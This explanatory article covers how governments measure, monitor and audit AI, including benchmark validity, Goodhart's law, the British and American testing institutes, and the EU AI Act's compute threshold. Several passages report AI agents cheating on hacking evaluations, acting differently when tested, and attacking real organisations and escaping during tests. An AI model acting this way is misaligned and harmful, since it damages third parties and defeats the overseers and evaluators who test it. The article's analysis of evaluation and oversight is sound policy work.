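# Measuring, monitoring and auditing AI as public policy: what can be measured, what gets audited, and where it falls short

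## What measuring, monitoring and auditing AI involve

Measuring, monitoring and auditing are ways of finding out what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, how they behave once people use them, and whether the companies that build them obey the law and keep their own promises. These practices predate AI. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, pointed out that governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic data, but did not yet govern AI as systematically. By September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA had signed a document at the White House in which they voluntarily promised to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

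Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out computer tasks by themselves.

### Measurement, monitoring, evaluation and audit

Measurement means using a stated procedure to assign a number or grade to a property of an AI system, a company or an effect on society. For example, a researcher can measure one kind of bias by counting how often a face-recognition program makes mistakes on women's faces and how often it does on men's. Whittlestone and Clark define measurement more loosely as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, so a rough estimate counts if it narrows the range of possible answers.

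Monitoring means repeating measurements over time, or watching systems in use, to notice change or harm. In 2018 a research project, Gender Shades, found that several companies' face recognition programs worked unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its program in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such programs and also found large disparities. Both were one-time checks. A government monitoring the programs would keep repeating the test, because vendors keep updating them with new photographs and old results may no longer hold.

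An evaluation tests an AI system's abilities or behaviour under set conditions, for example by giving a chatbot a few hundred school mathematics problems and marking the answers. A benchmark is an evaluation whose questions and marking scheme stay fixed so that people can compare systems.

In an audit, someone independent of a system's developer or user checks the system against a stated standard or claim. For example, New York City law requires an outside firm to examine whether an employer's hiring software treats men and women alike. A company that tests its own model has carried out an evaluation, and the result may be sound, but nobody independent has checked it.

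Definitions of these terms vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. It uses "assessment" to cover both.

### From a property to a decision

Much of what policymakers want to know about AI, including how dangerous a model is, cannot be measured directly. A health ministry, for example, may fear that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. To assess such a risk, evaluators choose a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the property they care about. They run the test, infer an ability from the score, and infer a risk from the ability. Someone then compares the result with a threshold and acts on it.

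Choosing what to examine can cause problems before any test exists. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that hard-to-study harms get overlooked. Developers can easily spot a model's openly hostile remarks about a group of people and train the model not to make them, while subtler biases in its word associations persist and attract less attention. Even a specific concern has to be defined before it can be measured, because two teams can use the same word and measure different things. *Position* (2025), which borrows from measurement theory in the social sciences, distinguishes between the loose background concept, the explicit definition researchers settle on, the measuring instrument and the measurements it yields.

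Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things, such as personality, that they could not check directly. If the ministry's experts choose an exam about pathogens, a high mark might mean that the AI can guide someone through making a weapon, or only that it has a good general knowledge of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, gives this example, along with hacking competitions that may test puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real network.

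Many AI benchmarks come without evidence that they measure what they are meant to. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning over several steps, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one. The claim is whatever people then conclude about the model's reasoning. Any of the four can go wrong. For example, a model may have seen the problem during training, or it may reason correctly but lose the mark because it wrote the answer in the wrong format. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of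 the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mainly tracked general capability. A company's "safety" score on such a benchmark could rise simply because its models had become more capable.

Running the test introduces its own errors. About 12% of the benchmarks in the review took all their questions from datasets that happened to be at hand, and another 27% took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles large numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the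 usual 95% margin for its true rate runs from about 50% to about 70%, so a five-point gap between two models may be due to chance. Evaluators can also be short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, reported having four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. Under the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

A test can show that a model has an ability more reliably than it can show that the model lacks it. If the chatbot answers the pathogen questions well, and had not seen them before, it has the knowledge, but a poor score may only mean that the evaluators failed to draw the knowledge out. The chatbot may have refused to answer, because companies train their public models to decline such questions. This is why Brundage and colleagues list versions with few safeguards among the things an auditor may need.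 A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that evaluation results show what a model can do but cannot by themselves express risk. To estimate the risk, the ministry would also have to know who can use the chatbot, how many of those people want a weapon, what laboratory skill and materials they would still need, and whether the safeguards hold. A system assessed under restricted access may also pose different risks once a company connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to other users, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

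Many AI companies set thresholds for a model's abilities instead of estimating risk afresh each time. In the usual sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a company first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial assistance with weapons development. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests those, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Setting the threshold still requires inferring risk from ability, so a badly placed threshold will mislead however good the test is. Results close to the threshold are also unreliable because of the margins of error described above, and the Forum suggests that outside assessors repeat those tests in particular.

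An evaluation may lead to a decision to release or block a model, give it more or less autonomy, send a case to a human reviewer or undo a change. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) puts these options at the end of a flow chart that starts with what could go wrong and what would be unacceptable, then moves to what to measure. This order is useful because a company that sets its threshold before testing will find it harder to change the threshold afterwards. But even when every earlier step goes right, the final decision can still fail if those in charge let other priorities override a correct result.

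### Goodhart's law

Using a proxy often changes how well it measures, which the chain so far has not taken into account. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later broadened this into the version now best known, that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to AI: a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the underlying ability, and that link weakens once developers try to raise the score itself, for instance by training on data that contain the test questions.

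This can happen on Chatbot Arena without any cheating on the questions. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking that companies like to advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that an undisclosed policy let a small group of companies test many variants of a model in private and release only the one with the best score. Some of the gain is luck. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and each score has an independent, bell-shaped random error with a standard deviation of ten points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 15 points above the true level. This gives the company an advantage in the ranking over a rival that submitted only one model, even though the company has not improved its own.

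### What auditors examine, who they are and what they see

An auditor can examine a model, a product in use or a company's practices. *Auditing large language models* (2023) bases its auditing scheme on this division. Imagine a hospital that offers patients an advice service built on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. A model audit would examine the underlying model's abilities and limits before anyone adapts it for a specific use. An application audit would check whether the hospital's service is legal and does its job safely, and should continue for as long as patients use the service. A governance audit would examine how the AI company manages quality, what incentives its staff have and who is accountable for what. The three types overlap in places. Training data, for example, could come up in a model audit or a governance audit.

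Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of the most advanced developers should focus mainly on the company. Thieves can steal an unreleased model and staff can misuse it, and no test of the public product would reveal either danger. They call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part and draw conclusions about the whole. They also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

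*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes the three conventional kinds of assessment. In a first-party assessment, a company checks its own products. In a second-party assessment, someone on the other side of a contract, such as a city buying the software, does the checking or hires a firm to do it. In a third-party assessment, an independent assessor becomes involved specifically to carry out the audit, usually against standards set beforehand.

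An outside specialist whom the developer pays is hard to classify. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts the developer's contractors as second parties and keeps "third party" for organisations that have no contract with it. Much of the industry uses the term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's third-party assessments include some in which outsiders mainly contribute expertise or extra staff to the developer's own testing, and these are not audits by the definition given earlier. "Third-party tested" in a company's announcement is therefore not very informative unless readers also know who paid, who chose the tests and who could publish the results. Outsiders have less reason to overlook bad news, but they see far less than insiders do.

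What an assessor can learn about an AI system depends on their level of access. With black-box access, they can put questions to the system and study its answers, much as any customer could. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the activations that pass through it as it runs, and the freedom to train it further and study the results. Grey-box access falls in between, and might let an assessor see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. The paper adds a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a company made and deployed the system, such as documents, training data, source code and the findings of internal tests. An auditor of a company's practices depends mostly on this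 last kind, because a model's weights don't show, for example, who approved its release. Researchers have since run experiments to test how much the level of access matters.

### Why policymakers turn to these methods

One attraction of measurement is that a government can require it without first settling which dangers of AI are real. In their paper on evidence-based policy, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They give the example of food, where banning an ingredient is substantive and calls for good evidence that the ingredient is harmful, whereas requiring nutrition labels is a process rule and calls for much less evidence. They propose 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports,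 and call them all "risk-agnostic".

There is some evidence that people who disagree deeply about AI's long-run effects can support such measures. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow change, like that brought by electricity. The two groups compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All of them wanted independent auditors to evaluate advanced systems regularly and governments to build the expertise to track the industry.

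Measurement also supports other rules. A limit on bias in face recognition is of little use unless someone can test for bias, and test again after the next update. Whittlestone and Clark also expected that officials would learn enough from measuring AI to design better rules, and that they could intervene earlier and less restrictively than regulation usually allows.

This work can also begin before those other rules exist. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence about a risk may be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence. Their example is a law requiring developers to register any model whose cost or computing power exceeds a set threshold. They concede that the threshold may be a poor proxy for danger, in which case some companies would register models unnecessarily.

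## The 2021 proposal that governments monitor AI development

In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments track AI continuously. They believed AI kept surprising governments because officials lacked detailed, timely information about it. Companies such as Clearview AI had spread face recognition widely, and software for faking videos had improved quickly, before officials had good ways to examine either. Officials who wanted to know more tended to convene expert panels, which Whittlestone and Clark thought were too slow and too infrequent.

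They also thought governments could have avoided much of the surprise. Researchers had worked on these technologies for well over a decade and published scores on shared tests along the way, so a government that followed the scores could have started preparing years earlier.

### What governments would measure, and how

Under the proposal, governments would check whether AI systems already in use treat groups of people differently, whether they still work in unfamiliar surroundings, and how they affect society. To anticipate future systems, governments would also track which research fields are growing, how quickly test scores are rising, and how much computing power, data and money developers are using. For language models, the computing power used in training roughly indicates what the finished model can do, so knowing who was using a lot of it would give a government early warning of who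 was about to release a powerful system. The European Union has since made a version of this monitoring a legal duty.

A government can learn more by comparing several measures than by relying on one. For example, researchers test image recognition on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A variant called ImageNet-A contains photographs that programs often misclassify, and another, ImageNet-R, contains cartoons, sculptures and other renderings of the same kinds of object. If scores rise on the original set but barely change on the variants, programs are improving at the test faster than they are becoming reliable, and a government might fund research on reliability. Similar comparisons could show that AI tools for attacking computer networks were advancing faster than tools for defending them.

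Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the aims and keep the core data and software, while contracting out some of the work to universities and companies. Officials who did the measuring themselves could also advise colleagues elsewhere in government. If governments left the job to industry, companies might end up marking their own work. (Clark's employer is now one of the companies whose models government institutes test.)

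The proposal suggested starting with small pilots. A government could find out who is missing from AI datasets and pay to fill the gaps, hold competitions to find flaws in widely used image-recognition systems, or keep a national record of harms from AI. It could also measure AI use in each sector and track which economically important tasks AI was taking on, to prepare for changes in people's jobs.

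Each pilot would answer a question that a particular part of government already needed answered, to reduce the risk that a government would set up a measurement body and then ignore its numbers. To address concerns about privacy and trade secrets, officials would test products that any customer could buy, on existing datasets, with no special access to companies' internal information. If governments did nothing, according to the proposal, companies would fund measurement that suited their own commercial interests, and lawmakers would be surprised and legislate in haste.

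### The British and American institutes

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, inside its science ministry. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before companies release them, looking for abilities such as hacking, manipulating people and copying themselves. Whittlestone and Clark said governments would not need this privileged access, but a government that tested only what customers can buy would learn of a dangerous ability after the public had it.

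The institute has no regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) points out, so its access depends on the companies' consent. It also depended on the US government's consent, because the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining some frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). By October 2026 the British institute had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

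By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models but had shared the results mainly within government and with companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes often. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. It also estimated that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This is close to the kind of trend figure Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

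Testing has also created a danger. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on). The 2021 paper envisaged running a stored set of photographs through a face-recognition program, which carries no such risk.

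It is harder to judge how far the institute's findings reach decision-makers. Its chief technology officer has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. But in September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting it needed for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In a Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal. The institute could not have ordered Grok's maker to fix the problem even if its testers had foreseen it.

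The government has responded mainly with funding. In October it promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). It also plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, which would come close to the national record of harms proposed in the 2021 paper.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does similar work with much less money. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that tested face recognition in 2019. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about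 an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

CAISI has also lost much of its public role. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days. In June officials told it to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). In July, however, the British institute published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the open Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading US models at hacking. Since then CAISI's next director has resigned and the centre has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October CNA's *US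 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Either way, secret results may still guide officials, but they can't provide one of the benefits that Whittlestone and Clark expected. They wanted governments to publish rankings so that buyers could compare products and companies would compete to do well.

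### The White House debate on vetting models

The dispute over CAISI is part of a larger one about whether the US government should vet powerful models before release. In spring 2026 some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. A draft order in May would have let developers give the government up to 90 days' access to a model. President Trump postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

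Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

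In practice the government has sometimes intervened. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision instead. Whittlestone and Clark had expected governments that did not measure AI to make hurried policy, but the United States had a capable testing body and, in Transformer's account, still responded chaotically.

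The administration finished the voluntary framework in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it would exempt some models that anyone can download. By the British estimate, an open model could match a vetted model's hacking ability within about half a year, and it might never face review if it were cheap enough. Outsiders cannot check how the exemption works, because the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

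Before Trump signed the order, Emma Hatheway objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that reviewing a model without consequences is not real oversight, and that companies should not help design their own review. Hatheway would rather fund a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, which would publish their methods and results. Sacks and other advisers worried instead that overzealous testing would slow companies down. The text of the order supports Hatheway's first objection better than events do, since the government did hold back several models. It did so without published criteria, so developers could not know in advance what would get a model blocked, and the public could not tell whether the reasons were good.

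The latest steps again rely on the companies. In an accord signed in September, six of them promised "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Congress may go further now that Democrats have won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a business group's call for mandatory incident reporting and for government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Members of Congress are also reworking a federal bill that would add audit requirements.

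### Measuring AI's effect on productivity

Governments have put less money into monitoring AI's effects on society than into AI security. The British budget of October 2026 gave the AI Economics Institute another £23 million and the AI Security Institute £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Still, productivity, or output per hour of work, should be one of the easier effects to track, because statistical agencies measured it long before AI.

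The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses on whether they use AI, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly publishes output per hour. Gross domestic product (GDP) includes investment in data centres. However, heavy AI use and investment do not necessarily produce a clear rise in measured productivity.

One reason is that the numbers measure different things. The Census survey counts businesses, so a shop whose owner drafts adverts with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI. The productivity figure reflects everything that changes output per hour, not just AI. Spending on data centres adds to GDP even if they are never used for anything useful.

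That spending also adds less to US GDP than its size suggests, because GDP counts what a country produces and so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on imported chips and other imported equipment, the project directly adds only $30 million to GDP. Factories outside the United States make most advanced chips, so the gap can be large.

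Heavy use of AI can also have little visible effect on productivity statistics. Suppose a quarter of workers use AI and it saves each of them 4% of their time. If they spend all the saved time producing more, output per hour across the economy rises by about 1%. Spread over four years, this is a quarter of a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often moves by more than that for other reasons, such as a recession or a change in the mix of industries. The gain shrinks if workers spend some of the saved time correcting the AI's mistakes, and it may not show up at all where AI improves a service in ways that prices don't reflect. Firms may also need years to reorganise their work around a new tool. So a year of ordinary productivity growth would be some evidence against a large jump from AI, but little evidence for or against a modest one.

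Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead, because well-run firms may both adopt AI sooner and grow faster anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving AI to a random half of a group of workers and timing everyone on the same tasks. The British AI Security Institute and the government's Future of Work Unit have run a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks. Such studies can isolate AI's effect on the tasks they include, but they cannot show whether writing memos faster increases a firm's sales. For now, governments can measure fairly well how many businesses use AI, but can only roughly estimate what difference it makes.

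### What is easy to count

If productivity is this hard to measure, other effects on society will be harder, and officials may neglect them. Under the American vetting order, for example, only a model's hacking ability determines whether it becomes a "covered frontier model", so a model that hacks poorly but is very good at manipulating people would not be reviewed. Hatheway complains that CAISI, too, focuses on national security and leaves out public concerns such as privacy and the reliability of information.

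Slow changes are especially easy to miss, and the most serious may be the gradual loss of human influence over institutions. People have some influence over governments and companies partly because those institutions need their work and cooperation. As AI takes over more of the work, that influence could weaken even if every AI system passes its tests.

A benefits office might use software to recommend a decision on each claim and have a caseworker approve it. The office could still report that a human reviews 100% of decisions after the caseworkers have stopped reading the files. A more careful ministry might count how often caseworkers overrule the software, but a fall in that rate could mean either that the software has improved or that the staff have stopped checking. If the ministry then sets a target for overruling, caseworkers can meet it by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

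Whittlestone and Clark concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that measures and datasets will not be enough to assess the range of AI's effects on society, and that researchers must also study how AI interacts with social forces. They reply that those researchers can use imperfect data to decide where to look. In the benefits office, a sudden fall in the overruling rate would be a good reason to send someone to sit with the caseworkers for a week. Governments can also create measures where none exist. The AI Security Institute, for instance, has analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents perform. Such an analysis could show agents moving into administrative work, though not whether the people in charge could still overrule them.

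The reply is convincing as long as officials treat the numbers as a reason to investigate further. It is much weaker if they take a lack of bad numbers as a sign that all is well, or if they spend the whole budget on risks that can be counted. But slow changes give the strongest reason to start early, because people can see a gradual decline only by comparing it with earlier figures, which can't be collected later. If the benefits office starts recording in 2026 how often its staff overrule the software and how long they spend on each file, an inquiry in 2036 can see what has changed.

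## Training compute as a legal trigger in the European Union

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track how much computing power AI developers use. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes legal duties based on the amount used to train a model. A company that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training must, among other things, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

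Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

EU lawmakers wanted to catch models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, but they recognised that a model's full abilities may become clear only after people start using it, so they needed something they could check earlier. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models improve smoothly at predicting text as training compute grows, and models that predicted text better had usually been more capable in other ways too.

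A developer can estimate training compute in advance with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

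Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold, and Meta could have calculated it before training began. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N includes only that fraction.

Training on this scale is also hard to hide. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, Llama's training would occupy 16,000 chips for more than two months. The chips alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies supplying the chips and electricity would know about it. But a regulator can't tell what a data centre is running just by seeing it. Most leading companies no longer publish N or D, so outsiders can only estimate the compute behind the newest models. The AI Act relies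 on developers to report that they have crossed the threshold, or will cross it, within two weeks of doing so or learning that they will.

### What happens above the threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market.

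A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on factors such as the number of users, the quality of the training data, how independently the model can act and what tools it can use. Without this power, a developer could avoid the extra duties just by training efficiently.

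Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, especially before release, and attack them to find weaknesses. They also have to reduce the risks they find, monitor the models once they are on the market, and protect them from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation.

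The Act is vague about who does the testing. *Recital 114* in the European Commission's edition mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets firmer terms that companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company must bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as run its own tests. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also calls for giving evaluators enough time, for example 20 business days for most tests.

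In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, went further than the recital and called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This makes little difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, but it could matter for Meta, which refused to sign in 2025. Meta would have to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and could point to the word "internal" in the recital.

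### The 2026 amendments and the first months of enforcement

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) pointed out, although some companies took the amendment for a general pause. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

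Since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to fix problems and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the testing would work. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. It can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and more. It may also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When choosing outside experts, it considers whether they have had contracts with the company in the past 12 months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

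On paper, the AI Office can demand far more access than the British AI Security Institute can, but it has fewer people to use it. Of the office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The July amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget negotiations. In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

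So far the office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August, in two batches described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One covered security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers too, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites companies that build products on someone else's model to report suspected violations.

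Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations. The office asked both companies for details in the autumn. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

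The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the AI Office would not apply the rules to the test phase as such, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market. If the lawyers are right, no choice of compute threshold will help much. Training compute can alert the office to a powerful model months before its release, but the office would have little power over what the model does until then.

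### The thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Llama 3.1 is over the European threshold but well under the Californian one. SB 53's heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

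New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also required that the training compute cost more than $100 million. It covered cheaper models too, if a developer made them by distillation (training a model on a larger model's output) and spent more than $5 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, with the same $500 million revenue test for developers.

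The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It had set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that such a model could be as worrying as a general model trained with a thousand times as much compute.

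The American laws apply their compute thresholds more rigidly than the European one does. In California, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do, and a developer above the threshold can't get an exemption by proving that its model is harmless. This is simpler for companies and leaves less room for lobbying over individual models, but it makes the states more dependent on compute being a good proxy. California does at least require a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027, in case they become outdated.

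### Where the proxy weakens

The most obvious problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable or better models with less compute. In December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched or beat Llama on most standard tests. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total and about a third of the European threshold.

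V3 is an especially efficient model, but it fits a long trend. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If this pace has continued, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act came into force would take about 9 × 10^23 by December 2026. Their range for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, so the figure could be anywhere between about 2 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

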